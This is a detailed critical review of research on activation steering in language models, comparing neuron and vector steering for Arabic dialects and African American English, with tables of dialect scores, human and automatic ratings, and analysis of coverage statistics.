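The syntactic class had the highest bias in all six models. Its main feature is negative concord, in which more than one negative word expresses a single negation. Preverbal markers also had a fairly strong effect, while auxiliary and aspectual markers had smaller ones. In every class, the average bias favoured the standard.

The pattern is consistent across models, but it does not prove that negative concord causes the bias. A tweet with "ain't nobody" may also contain slang, unusual spellings or other AAE grammar. The bias is also a difference between the log-probabilities of whole continuations, so longer continuations can produce larger values. A cleaner test would change only the negation in each sentence.

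### Choosing layers by causal tracing

The researchers built a direction for each layer. They took the activation at the last token of each context, subtracted the standard version's activation from the AAE version's, averaged the differences over 7,000 pairs and scaled the result to length 1. The AAE directions therefore depend much more on the activation at a single position than the Arabic directions do, since those average over all the tokens of a sentence.

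They then used causal tracing to decide where to add the directions. This technique damages part of the input and tests which internal states undo the effect when restored. The researchers took 1,200 tweets with AAE features and added random noise to the input vectors for the feature words. They restored the undamaged activation at one layer and one token, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the AAE continuation. They repeated this for every layer to get an average recovery score for each.

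They steered the four layers with the largest recoveries, using the update

h_new = h + βwv̂

Here β is the overall strength, and w is the layer's share of the four recoveries. If the recoveries were 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weights would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With β at 0.8, the vectors added at the four layers would have lengths of 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08.

Tracing seems to help. The researchers compared the traced layers with the single best layer, four random layers and the four middle layers, tuning the strength separately for each. The traced layers gave the lowest bias in all six models, by 2 to 5 points over the next-best option. Four random layers still achieved about 30% to 70% of the reduction, so the effect does not depend on finding exactly the right layers. In the two Phi models, however, only the traced layers made AAE text more predictable than it was without steering. Some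 of the traced layers' advantage could come from weighting, because they had unequal weights while the random and middle layers had equal weights.

The strengths are surprisingly small. The researchers tried β from 0.1 to 1, so the lengths of the four added vectors sum to at most 1. They chose 0.8 for Gemma-3, whereas *Playing Devil's Advocate* tried coefficients of at least 500 in a Gemma model. The two studies may have scaled their vectors differently, and it is hard to tell how large a change 0.8 makes without knowing the lengths of the activations.

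### Effects of steering on AAE

The researchers chose β for each model on 1,000 validation pairs and tested it on 2,000 others. They compared steering with two prompts, one with instructions to treat the two varieties as equivalent and judge only by meaning, and the other with four solved examples of matching the dialect. They also compared it with context-aware decoding (CAD), which favours tokens that the context makes more likely, and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights.

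The first four numeric columns show how often each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE context. The last two show how steering changed perplexity on continuations in each variety.

| Model | Unsteered | Four examples | LoRA | Steered | AAE perplexity | Standard American English perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% | −13.3% | +4.5% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% | −3.5% | +19.4% |
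| Mistral | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% | −6.6% | +2.6% |
| DeepSeek | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% | −6.9% | +0.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% | −8.6% | +0.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% | −5.3% | +1.3% |

Steering increased how often the models chose AAE by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50.1% and 66.2%. No alternative increased it as much. After a standard context, the models still chose the standard continuation about as often as before; the largest drop was 2.9 points, in the DeepSeek model. They remained better at matching the standard dialect than at matching AAE.

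Steering also made AAE text more predictable in every model, by 3.5% to 13.3%. This result is less certain, because the confidence intervals with and without steering overlap in most models. Steering made Standard American English less predictable, by less than 5% in five models but by 19.4% in Phi-3. Gemma-3's perplexities may be less reliable than the other models', because the study revised its unsteered value for AAE from 14,298 to 133.4.

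The forced-choice percentages depend heavily on where the researchers cut the sentences. When they cut at the exact midpoint in a separate check, unsteered Phi-4 chose AAE after an AAE context 60.1% of the time instead of 40.1%, a change as large as the effect of steering. The mismatched continuation comes from the other version of the sentence, so a bad cut can repeat or omit words at the join, and the model then avoids that continuation for reasons unrelated to dialect. The methods can still be compared fairly because they were all tested on the same items, but the absolute percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would write AAE. The log-probability bias barely changed with the cut.

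On that measure, the researchers claim that steering reduces bias 5 to 20 times more than prompting. That comparison uses the prompt that tells the model to ignore dialect-specific wording, an odd instruction for eliciting dialect. Steering still did best in all six models, but its margin over the prompt that gives four examples was much smaller. It reduced bias only 1.2 times as much as that prompt in Phi-3, about twice as much in Phi-4, and 5.3 times as much in Gemma-3.

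As in Arabic, too much steering could strengthen a model's preference for dialect while making it worse at predicting dialect text. At a β of 1, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation in 70% of the validation pairs, its highest rate. Its perplexity on AAE fell from 122 without steering to 110 at a β of 0.4, but rose to 140 at a β of 1. Its perplexity on Standard American English rose from 27 without steering to 45 at a β of 1. The four models outside the Phi family showed no comparable damage at that strength.

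Steering at the selected strengths did not seem to affect general ability. Accuracy on samples of two standard benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, changed by −1.5 to +2.5 points, which is within sampling error.

The models also became more consistent when labelling the sentiment of a tweet and its standard translation. In Llama-3.1, for example, the share of matching labels rose from 51% to 65%. It is not obvious why, since adding the same vector to both versions does not bring them closer together at the layer where the steering begins. The shift might cause later layers to reduce the difference, but agreement would also rise if steering made the model assign one label more often.

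### Judgements by AAE speakers

Most of these tests score continuations that the researchers supplied. To examine text that the models wrote, three AAE speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 contexts, each with at least one grammatical AAE marker. The speakers saw each pair in random order and did not know which continuation was steered.

| Question | Steered | Unsteered | Tie |
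|---|---|---|---|
| Which better matches the dialect of the context? | 73.0% | 9.8% | 17.2% |
| Which follows more naturally? | 63.3% | 10.6% | 26.1% |
| Which uses AAE in an exaggerated way? | 5.1% | 35.2% | – |

This is the study's best evidence that steering improves actual writing. The annotators were members of the research team, but they did not know which condition each text came from, which limits how much their role could have influenced them. They rated the steered text as less exaggerated, which is unexpected because a push towards AAE might have produced more caricature. Perhaps the unsteered models tend either to switch to standard English or to imitate AAE crudely. The researchers conclude only that steering does not make the models overuse AAE features.

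Neither the Arabic study nor the AAE study tested random directions of the same length. *Playing Devil's Advocate* compared each of its directions with ten random vectors, which shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model in general. The AAE speakers' strong preference for the steered text makes a purely random effect unlikely, but that control would help in interpreting the smaller changes in perplexity and sentiment labels.

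The AAE study also shows that adding a direction is enough to move a model towards AAE, but it did not test whether changing a few neurons would do the same. Researchers could test this with the same corpus by running LAPE on the tweets and their standard translations, fixing the selected neurons at their average values for AAE, and scoring the result on the same 2,000 pairs. LAPE can overlook neurons that several Arabic dialects share, but this problem would not arise with only two varieties.

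## The two interventions on the same prompts

Elozeiri and colleagues gave ALLaM and Fanar the same 300 prompts in each of four dialects (Egyptian, Moroccan, Saudi and Syrian) and compared four conditions. In the first, the models answered without any intervention. In the second, they received a system message with an instruction to write the whole answer in the natural colloquial form of the target dialect and not in MSA. The other two were neuron steering and vector steering, with the settings from the tuning experiments. The models always picked the most probable next token and generated at most 128 tokens.

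The annotators rated the 7,200 unsteered, neuron-steered and vector-steered answers without knowing which model had written them. They did not rate the answers to the explicit instruction, so those have only ADI2 scores and ratings from the automatic judge.

### Scores on dialect prompts

Each cell below gives the ADI2 score, followed by the judge's average rating for authenticity, coherence and fluency.

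| Model and dialect | Unsteered | Instruction | Neurons | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 0.306 / 4.14 | 0.631 / 4.68 | 0.468 / 3.98 | 0.512 / 4.71 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 0.168 / 3.36 | 0.518 / 4.47 | 0.308 / 3.77 | 0.310 / 4.39 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 0.036 / 3.58 | 0.194 / 4.30 | 0.027 / 3.28 | 0.124 / 4.15 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 0.094 / 3.87 | 0.260 / 4.53 | 0.062 / 3.49 | 0.156 / 4.47 |
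| Fanar, Egyptian | 0.018 / 3.18 | 0.383 / 3.99 | 0.119 / 3.03 | 0.384 / 4.45 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 0.025 / 2.94 | 0.345 / 3.60 | 0.070 / 2.58 | 0.410 / 4.06 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 0.004 / 3.46 | 0.028 / 3.40 | 0.002 / 3.24 | 0.010 / 3.54 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 0.006 / 3.17 | 0.158 / 3.51 | 0.007 / 2.97 | 0.044 / 3.65 |

The explicit instruction had the highest ADI2 in six of the eight rows and nearly tied with vector steering in Fanar's Egyptian. The judge's average was higher for vector steering in five rows, including all four for Fanar. Asking for the dialect is therefore a strong alternative to steering, and it might do better with examples, which the system message did not contain. Robinson and colleagues found that putting five worked examples in the prompt consistently raised the ADI2 of Command-R+.

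Asking for a dialect also helps in translation. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) tested 16 models on translation from English into 16 Arabic dialects. Naming the dialect in the prompt generally improved the output substantially, although several multilingual models still tended to write Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

The instruction more than doubled ALLaM's Egyptian score, so the model can write much more Egyptian than it does by default. This result does not show how ALLaM encodes the dialect. Researchers could learn more about that by recording whether the instruction makes the Cairo neurons more active, moves the residual stream along the Egyptian direction, or does both.

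Neuron steering raised ADI2 for Egyptian and Moroccan in both models. It lowered the score slightly for Saudi, and for Syrian it lowered ALLaM's score and left Fanar's close to zero. Vector steering had a higher ADI2 than neuron steering in every case, but the difference was only 0.002 for Moroccan in ALLaM.

Elozeiri and colleagues tested the judge's ratings for statistical significance with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether the differences between two conditions on the same prompts consistently favour one of them. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of three pairs of conditions, eight pairings of model and dialect, and five measures (the four ratings and the average). They corrected for the number of tests to make chance findings less likely.

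Vector steering did significantly better than neuron steering in 38 of 40 tests and better than no intervention in 31 of 40. Neuron steering differed significantly from no intervention in 27 tests, but only seven of those differences favoured it. These counts overstate the independent evidence, because the average depends on three of the other measures and all five measures describe the same answers. The tests cover only the judge's ratings, not ADI2 or the annotators' ratings.

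### Annotators and the automatic judge

The annotators' ratings support a narrower conclusion that vector steering makes answers more dialectal than neuron steering does, but usually less fluent. Each cell gives the ratings for unsteered, neuron-steered and vector-steered answers, in that order.

| Model and dialect | Authenticity | Fluency | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 2.86 / 3.39 / 4.32 | 4.52 / 4.69 / 4.44 | 3.72 / 4.26 / 3.94 | 3.70 / 4.11 / 4.23 |
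| ALLaM, Moroccan | 2.44 / 3.13 / 3.78 | 4.32 / 3.93 / 3.76 | 3.15 / 3.80 / 3.35 | 3.30 / 3.62 / 3.63 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 1.67 / 1.54 / 3.36 | 4.92 / 4.96 / 4.87 | 4.03 / 3.82 / 3.98 | 3.54 / 3.44 / 4.07 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 2.60 / 2.35 / 3.97 | 4.61 / 4.79 / 4.62 | 3.87 / 4.04 / 3.83 | 3.69 / 3.72 / 4.14 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.06 / 1.32 / 3.42 | 4.81 / 4.29 / 4.28 | 4.65 / 4.41 / 3.87 | 3.51 / 3.34 / 3.86 |
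| Fanar, Moroccan | 1.46 / 2.18 / 3.26 | 3.86 / 3.53 / 2.18 | 3.70 / 2.88 / 2.53 | 3.01 / 2.86 / 2.66 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 1.14 / 1.08 / 1.13 | 4.91 / 4.95 / 4.79 | 3.95 / 3.75 / 3.94 | 3.33 / 3.26 / 3.29 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 1.12 / 1.26 / 2.37 | 4.82 / 4.45 / 4.41 | 4.64 / 3.95 / 4.08 | 3.53 / 3.22 / 3.62 |

Vector-steered text scored 0.64 to 2.10 points higher on authenticity than neuron-steered text in every row except Fanar's Saudi, where the scores were almost equal. But the annotators found neuron-steered text more fluent in all four dialects for both models, though only slightly for Fanar's Egyptian. They also found ALLaM's neuron-steered text more coherent in three dialects. The judge instead rated vector-steered text significantly more coherent in all eight rows and significantly more fluent in six.

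The disagreement affects how well neuron steering appears to work. For ALLaM's Egyptian, the judge's coherence rating fell from 4.41 without steering to 3.92 with neuron steering, while the annotators' rose from 3.72 to 4.26. Neuron steering was worse than no steering on the judge's average but clearly better on the annotators' average, where it came close to vector steering.

Vector steering seriously damaged Fanar's Moroccan, but the judge's ratings did not show it. The annotators' fluency rating fell from 3.86 to 2.18 and their coherence rating from 3.70 to 2.53, so their average fell even though authenticity rose by 1.8 points. The judge's coherence rating rose slightly, from 3.89 to 4.07, and its average rose by more than a point.

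Elozeiri and colleagues mention this exception but say that the annotators confirmed the gains in authenticity for all eight combinations of model and dialect. The annotators did not confirm the gain for Fanar in the Saudi dialect, where authenticity was 1.140 without steering and 1.130 with vector steering. The judge's scores had shown a small but significant gain of 0.20 points.

The agreement figures help show which of the judge's ratings to trust. The table gives weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

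| Rating | Judge with annotators | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect authenticity | 0.783 | 0.760 |
| MSA formality | 0.660 | 0.673 |
| Coherence | 0.275 | 0.512 |
| Fluency | 0.144 | 0.506 |

Elozeiri and colleagues consider the judge a reliable substitute for human raters and attribute its low agreement with them on coherence and fluency to the subjectivity of those ratings. But the annotators agreed with each other much more than with the judge, so subjectivity is not the whole explanation. The judge was within one point of the annotators on fluency 84.6% of the time, but this is easy when most ratings are near the top of the scale.

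Robinson and colleagues used human raters because language models are less accurate at judging varieties with little training data. The judge here recognizes dialects as well as a human does but is poor at judging how well the text is written. The 16 significant tests that favour vector steering on authenticity and MSA formality are therefore the most convincing of the 38.

The human ratings have weaknesses too. Only two annotators rated each dialect, and each dialect had a different pair, so comparisons between dialects are risky. The Moroccan pair gave ALLaM's vector-steered answers 3.78 for authenticity and 3.72 for MSA formality. Taken literally, these scores mean the text was close to both natural Moroccan and formal MSA. The judge gave the same answers 1.57 for formality, so perhaps the annotators understood the formality scale differently.

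The limit of 128 tokens may also have lowered some coherence ratings. In a timing test on 30 Egyptian prompts, 56.7% of ALLaM's vector-steered answers reached the limit, compared with 43.3% of its unsteered answers. Vector steering made the average answer about 14 tokens longer, while neuron steering hardly changed its length. An answer that stops mid-sentence looks less coherent, so a higher limit might narrow the gap in coherence between the two methods.

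### What ADI2 misses

An answer can get a high ADI2 score without doing what the user asked. In one published example, a user asked ALLaM in Moroccan to rephrase "Could you discount this to twenty dollars, please?" With vector steering, the model returned the user's own sentence with small changes in spelling. With neuron steering, it rephrased the request, using a different verb and replacing "please" with a blessing. Robinson and colleagues delete copies of the prompt before computing ADI2, because some models repeat it, but an inexact copy could be missed and would then count as good Moroccan, although the user had written nearly all of it.

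ADI2 also does not measure whether an answer preserves the meaning. A Syrian prompt asks for a simpler version of the lyric "Even if the whole world were against me, I wouldn't give you up." With vector steering, ALLaM answered in Syrian, but in its version the speaker could not give the other person up if everyone united against that person, rather than against the speaker.

The classifier for the country's dialect has a different problem, because many sentences are valid in several dialects. *NADI 2024* (Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Where does he play? I haven't seen him", which annotators accepted as Algerian, Palestinian and Yemeni. Its dialectness rating is 0.64. If a classifier divided its probability equally among the three countries, the sentence would have an ADI2 of only 0.64 × 0.33 = 0.21 as a Palestinian answer, although it is valid in that dialect.

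Macro-ADI2, which counts the whole region, corrects for part of this. ALLaM scored 0.260 on ADI2 but 0.613 on macro-ADI2 when instructed to write Syrian, so much of its apparent failure was probably confusion with neighbouring dialects. ADI2 is better at showing whether a text is dialectal than which dialect it is in. Robinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between ADI2 and the dialectness rating alone on dialect prompts.

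That rating comes from *ALDi* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2023), which requires that such a measure at least rate a dialect sentence higher than its MSA translation. Because the rating meets this requirement, it is useful for comparing answers to the same prompt, but ADI2's absolute values remain hard to interpret.

Other automatic metrics would not solve these problems. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* found that metrics based on a reference translation can undervalue good dialect because dialect spelling varies widely. COMET, which uses a trained model, tended to give higher scores to text resembling MSA and could not penalize the wrong dialect.

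Elozeiri and colleagues also compared the methods on only the 200 prompts per dialect that were not travel phrases from MADAR. Vector steering still had a higher judge's average than neuron steering in all eight combinations of model and dialect, and a higher ADI2 in seven. The exception was ALLaM in Egyptian, where neuron steering had an ADI2 of 0.470 and vector steering 0.429.

The scores on the travel phrases alone follow from these figures, since they made up 100 of the original 300 prompts. For ALLaM's Egyptian, they are

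vector: 3 × 0.512 − 2 × 0.429 = 0.678

neurons: 3 × 0.468 − 2 × 0.470 = 0.464

Vector steering's lead in the full test thus came entirely from the travel phrases, the kind of text used to compute the direction. The pattern was reversed for Moroccan in ALLaM, where neuron steering led on the travel phrases by 0.442 to 0.338 and vector steering led on the other prompts by 0.296 to 0.241. Without significance tests for ADI2, neither pattern is strong evidence about whether the direction works best on familiar text.

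### Prompts in Modern Standard Arabic

The methods differed most clearly when the prompt contained no dialect. Elozeiri and colleagues wrote 300 synthetic prompts in MSA and tried to steer the answers into six dialects. Neuron steering scored zero on ADI2 and received the lowest possible authenticity rating. A model that simply answered in MSA would score about the same, so the intervention seems to have had no useful effect. This may be because dialect neurons barely activate on MSA text, so multiplying their activations changes little.

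Vector steering produced some dialect, far more in ALLaM than in Fanar. The authenticity ratings come from the judge because the annotators did not take part in this test.

| Target dialect | ALLaM: ADI2 | ALLaM: authenticity | Fanar: ADI2 | Fanar: authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.215 | 4.11 | 0.059 | 2.23 |
| Moroccan | 0.293 | 4.00 | 0.102 | 2.19 |
| Lebanese | 0.108 | 3.27 | 0.008 | 1.65 |
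| Syrian | 0.080 | 3.30 | 0.004 | 1.45 |
| Qatari | 0.069 | 2.33 | 0.002 | 1.17 |
| Saudi | 0.046 | 2.64 | 0.000 | 1.12 |

With no dialect in the prompt to copy, ALLaM's Moroccan score was almost as high as with Moroccan prompts (0.310). Fanar's Saudi answers were still in MSA, although their average rating was 3.61 out of 5.

Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that neuron steering can reinforce a dialect but cannot start one. Their results support this only for the neurons they selected and the multiplication they used. Other neurons, or a different operation on the same neurons, might be able to start a dialect.

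### What else differed between the methods

The two methods differed in at least five ways besides whether they acted on a few neurons or on a whole direction, so the comparison is less informative than it would be if that were the only difference.

| | Neuron steering | Vector steering |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Multiplies activations | Adds a vector |
| Location | Neurons in many layers, mostly late ones | One layer, between 19 and 23 |
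| Contrast used for selection | Each variety against all the others | One dialect against MSA |
| Tokens steered | All | The first 30 |
| Tuning | One amplification factor per model | Separate layer and coefficient for Egyptian and Moroccan |

Elozeiri and colleagues tuned vector steering more thoroughly, which gave it an advantage but probably explains little of the gap. They tuned neither method on Saudi or Syrian, and annotators still rated ALLaM's authenticity in those dialects 1.8 and 1.6 points higher with vector steering.

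Depth is also an unlikely explanation in ALLaM, because vector steering worked at late layers too. In Fanar, vector steering worked best in the middle layers, so the neurons' late position may have made intervening on them less effective.

The contrast is a more serious problem, because the direction includes contributions from neurons that all the dialects share, and LAPE can miss those neurons. If neuron steering failed because LAPE left them out, the failure would show a weakness in LAPE and would not be evidence that dialect depends on very many neurons.

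The choice between multiplying and adding could matter just as much. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, steered a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by adding a constant to the activation of a single neuron. This adds a fixed multiple of the neuron's output vector v to the residual stream. They set the constant to

b = d × m / ‖v‖

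where m is the typical length of a residual-stream vector and d is the strength. The added vector then has length dm, so a d of 0.3 gives a push 30% as long as a typical residual-stream vector.

They wanted a chatbot character to sound emotionally guarded. To find a suitable neuron, they wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, then ranked neurons by the difference in average activation between the two kinds of reply, multiplied by the length of the neuron's output vector. One promising candidate was in layer 9. When they steered this neuron at a strength of 0.3, three language models rated the character's emotional distance at 2.6 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.1 without steering. Steering random neurons in the same layer equally strongly gave ratings of 1.2 to 2.0.

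The study used only nine test prompts, and in the human comparison many pairs of replies seemed about equally distant. Emotional distance is also a much simpler property than a dialect, which involves vocabulary and grammar throughout the text. Still, the experiment shows that adding to one neuron can be enough to start a style the model was not already using. Chawla and Dhiman's method of ranking neurons would suit the Arabic problem too, since it compares only two kinds of text and accounts for how strongly each neuron fires.

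*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that try to find where a model represents a particular variable, offers a template for a fairer comparison. One of its tests looks for the carried digit in addition. The researchers run the model on 17 + 25, which requires carrying a 1, and replace part of one hidden vector with the corresponding values from 30 + 47, which requires no carrying. If that part represents the carried digit, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

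Mueller and colleagues replace either a set of individual coordinates or a set of learned directions, keeping the hidden vector, the operation and the test the same. They call any coordinate of a hidden vector a neuron, so their results do not apply directly to neurons in the narrower sense used here.

For one variable in a set of multiple-choice science questions, intervening on learned directions in the model Gemma-2 produced the predicted output 88% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 82% for individual coordinates. At the best layer, coordinates did better (99% to 94%). For another variable, directions did better both on average (76% to 63%) and at the best layer (88% to 80%). The advantage of directions therefore depends on the variable and the layer, and under matched conditions it can be small or disappear.

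For a similar test of dialect, researchers could run the model on matched MSA and Egyptian sentences and use the neuron activations in one feed-forward block as the hidden vector. They could then replace either the activations of a few neurons or the vector's component along a learned direction, and compare how often each replacement changed the next word from MSA to Egyptian.

### From better steering to a distributed code

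Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that Arabic dialects are steerable mainly through distributed representations. They draw on two findings that do not support this conclusion equally. Vector steering works, which shows that moving the residual stream along the dialect direction can produce dialect, but not how many neurons normally move it that way. Adding the direction would work just as well if a single neuron normally caused all of that movement.

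The evidence for a distributed code therefore comes from the failure of neuron steering. If a few neurons carried the dialect, strengthening them should have worked, provided the experiments selected the right neurons and used an operation that can activate them. The Arabic experiments leave both conditions in doubt.

There is also a more general reason for caution. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector v with strength α is approximately

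change in output = αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each coordinate. If another vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then v + u has the same effect as v. For example, if the later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) give the same text. Observing the text cannot tell us which of the two the model uses.

They tested the idea on five traits, including formality, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors from two extraction methods had similar effects, although their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

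These experiments are less conclusive than the argument. In Llama, adding a random vector to the formality vector changed the next-token scores by more than half as much as the formality vector itself had, and in Qwen by almost as much. The texts may therefore have differed in ways that the trait classifiers did not measure. It is also odd that two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions affected sentiment in the same way. One possible explanation is that neither affected it much.

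A dialect direction can contain components for formality, spelling and typical travel vocabulary, and only some of them may cause the change in the text. A small group of neurons could produce those components while contributing little to the others.

A more direct test would turn the selected neurons into a steering vector of their own. For each neuron i, researchers would measure its average activation on matched Egyptian and MSA text and add up the corresponding changes in the residual stream:

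u = Σᵢ (average Egyptian activationᵢ − average MSA activationᵢ) × vᵢ

They would then scale u to the same length as the ordinary dialect direction and add it at the same layer for the same number of tokens, so that the two conditions differ only in direction. Repeating this with the ten, hundred and thousand neurons that contribute most would show how many it takes to match the full direction. If ten were enough to make the model answer an MSA prompt in Egyptian Arabic, the code would be sparse after all. If a thousand still fell well short, the case for a distributed code would be much stronger.

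## How much of the dialect direction the neurons span

Elozeiri and colleagues measured how much of the dialect direction the selected neurons could supply in principle, but they did not build a steering vector from those neurons. Their score, coverage, ranges from 4.67% to 20.55%. They use it to explain why neuron steering worked less well than vector steering.

### The coverage score

The calculation begins with the neurons on one dialect's list that sit in one layer. Each has an output vector, and the span of these vectors is everything one can make by scaling them and adding them together. One neuron spans a line, and two usually span a plane. The projection of the dialect direction onto the span is the vector in the span that comes closest to it. Coverage compares the squared lengths of the two:

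ρₗ = ‖projection of vₗ onto the span‖² / ‖vₗ‖²

Here vₗ is the dialect direction at layer l. Coverage is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the output vectors and 1 if it lies entirely within their span.

Suppose the dialect direction is (3, 4, 0) and the only selected neuron writes along the first axis. The direction's projection onto that axis is (3, 0, 0), which has 60% of the direction's length, but coverage uses squared length, so it is 9/25, or 36%. Adding a neuron that writes along the second axis raises coverage to 100%, while adding one that writes along the third axis doesn't change it, because the direction has no component there. Coverage doesn't depend on the lengths of the neurons' output vectors, so a neuron that barely affects the residual stream counts as much as one with a large effect.

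To get one number for a whole model, Elozeiri and colleagues add up the squared lengths over all layers before dividing:

ρ = Σₗ ‖projection of vₗ‖² / Σₗ ‖vₗ‖²

Layers with longer dialect directions therefore get more weight in the aggregate. If one layer's direction has length 1 and coverage 0%, and another's has length 3 and coverage 20%, the aggregate is 1.8/10, or 18%, while the simple average is 10%. Residual-stream vectors usually get longer with depth, so the aggregate probably reflects mainly the last layers, where most of the selected neurons are.

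Vector steering, however, added the direction at layers 19–23. In ALLaM, only about 30% of the entries on the neuron lists are in the first 29 layers. For Cairo, that would be about 13 neurons per layer, which can span very little of a direction with thousands of coordinates. So the aggregate of 20.55% for Cairo is a poor guide to how much of the steering direction the neurons span.

### Selected neurons and random neurons

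Any set of neurons will span part of any direction, so Elozeiri and colleagues compared each list with 1,000 random sets. Each random set had the same number of neurons in each layer as the list but shared none with it. The p value is the share of random sets that covered at least as much of the direction as the list did.

| City | ALLaM: selected | ALLaM: random | ALLaM: p | Fanar: selected | Fanar: random | Fanar: p |
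|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 20.55% | 11.51% | 0.001 | 10.31% | 4.99% | 0.001 |
| Beirut | 17.47% | 11.80% | 0.015 | 7.81% | 4.38% | 0.006 |
| Aleppo | 12.07% | 9.16% | 0.066 | 6.23% | 3.63% | 0.017 |
| Riyadh | 9.16% | 7.21% | 0.136 | 4.67% | 2.91% | 0.013 |
| Doha | 11.32% | 9.58% | 0.174 | 5.91% | 3.43% | 0.020 |
| Rabat | 19.34% | 18.90% | 0.388 | 10.10% | 5.64% | 0.001 |

The random sets of neurons covered between 2.91% and 18.90% of the dialect direction, which means that much of the selected neurons' raw coverage has nothing to do with dialect. Elozeiri and colleagues call the difference between selected and random coverage the lift. It averages 3.63 percentage points in ALLaM and 3.34 in Fanar.

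Raw coverage can be misleading. In ALLaM, the neurons selected for Rabat cover 19.34% of the dialect direction, the second-highest figure in the table, but random sets of neurons averaged 18.90%, and 388 of the 1,000 random sets covered at least as much as the selected neurons. In Fanar, the Rabat neurons cover only 10.10%, but random sets averaged 5.64%, so there is much stronger evidence that the selected neurons do better than chance.

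All six lists did better than chance in Fanar, but only Cairo's and Beirut's did in ALLaM. On average, Fanar's neurons had 1.8 times the coverage of random sets, compared with 1.3 times for ALLaM's. Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that ALLaM's neurons overlap more with the dialect directions in absolute terms, while Fanar's are more consistently aligned with them.

The p values make the evidence look a little stronger than it is. Elozeiri and colleagues corrected their tests of the judge's ratings for the number of comparisons, but report no correction for these twelve p values. After applying the same method to them, only Cairo in both models and Rabat in Fanar remain below 0.05. Beirut in Fanar is just above that threshold, at 0.054.

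In Fanar, a few random sets must have had far higher coverage than the rest. The Aleppo list's coverage is 5.66 standard deviations above the random average. If random coverage followed a normal distribution, a random set would reach that level about once in 100 million draws, but about 17 of the 1,000 sets did.

One possible explanation is that a single neuron's output vector lies unusually close to the dialect direction. LAPE would have missed this neuron, since the random draws exclude the neurons it selected. Based on the average number of Aleppo neurons in Fanar's last five layers, about 18 of 1,000 random sets would include any given neuron from those layers. Inspecting the random sets with the highest coverage would show whether such a neuron exists.

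The baseline also doesn't control for how often neurons fire. A neuron had to fire often for at least one variety to get on a list, but the random sets can include neurons that rarely fire. Frequently active neurons might write along common directions in the residual stream whether or not they respond to dialect. Comparing the lists with neurons that fire equally often but for all varieties would test this.

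### Why so few neurons can span so much

Elozeiri and colleagues report in their abstract that the neurons occupy "under 1% of MLP dimensions" but span 5% to 21% of the dialect direction. They warn in an appendix that raw coverage is not enough to show alignment, but the abstract gives no random baseline, so a reader could easily conclude that each selected neuron accounts for twenty times its proportional share of the direction.

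The two percentages have different denominators. The first is a share of all the neurons in the model, while coverage depends on how many neurons a layer contributes compared with the width of the residual stream, meaning the number of coordinates in it. If k output vectors point in random, independent directions in a space of d dimensions, they cover on average

expected coverage = k/d

The squared length of any direction is the sum of its squared components along d perpendicular axes. If the axes are randomly oriented, then by symmetry each squared component contributes 1/d of the total on average, so k of them contribute k/d.

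*ALLaM*, by Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024), describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with the Llama 2 architecture, which has a width of 4,096 at that size. HUMAIN's page for the released model, *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview*, confirms that it is the version trained from scratch. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) identifies Gemma-2-9B as the base of the Fanar model that Elozeiri and colleagues tested. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the width of that base as 3,584.

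Fanar's Rabat list has 3,604 neurons, which is only 0.6% of the model's neurons but more than the width of the model's residual stream. If they were all in one layer, they would almost certainly span every direction there, and coverage at that layer would be 100% for any direction, whether Moroccan, Egyptian or random.

The real lists are spread over many layers, so chance coverage is lower. The table below compares two simple estimates with the random coverage that Elozeiri and colleagues measured. The "even spread" column divides each list equally among all layers. The "late layers" column gives the average for the last three layers of ALLaM, which contain 69.5% of the entries across all its lists, and the last five of Fanar, which contain 50.6%. This estimate assumes that each city's list follows the same pattern.

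| List | k/d, even spread | k/d, late layers | Measured random coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Cairo | 0.9% | 7.0% | 11.51% |
| ALLaM, Rabat | 1.5% | 11.5% | 18.90% |
| Fanar, Cairo | 2.1% | 8.9% | 4.99% |
| Fanar, Rabat | 2.4% | 10.2% | 5.64% |

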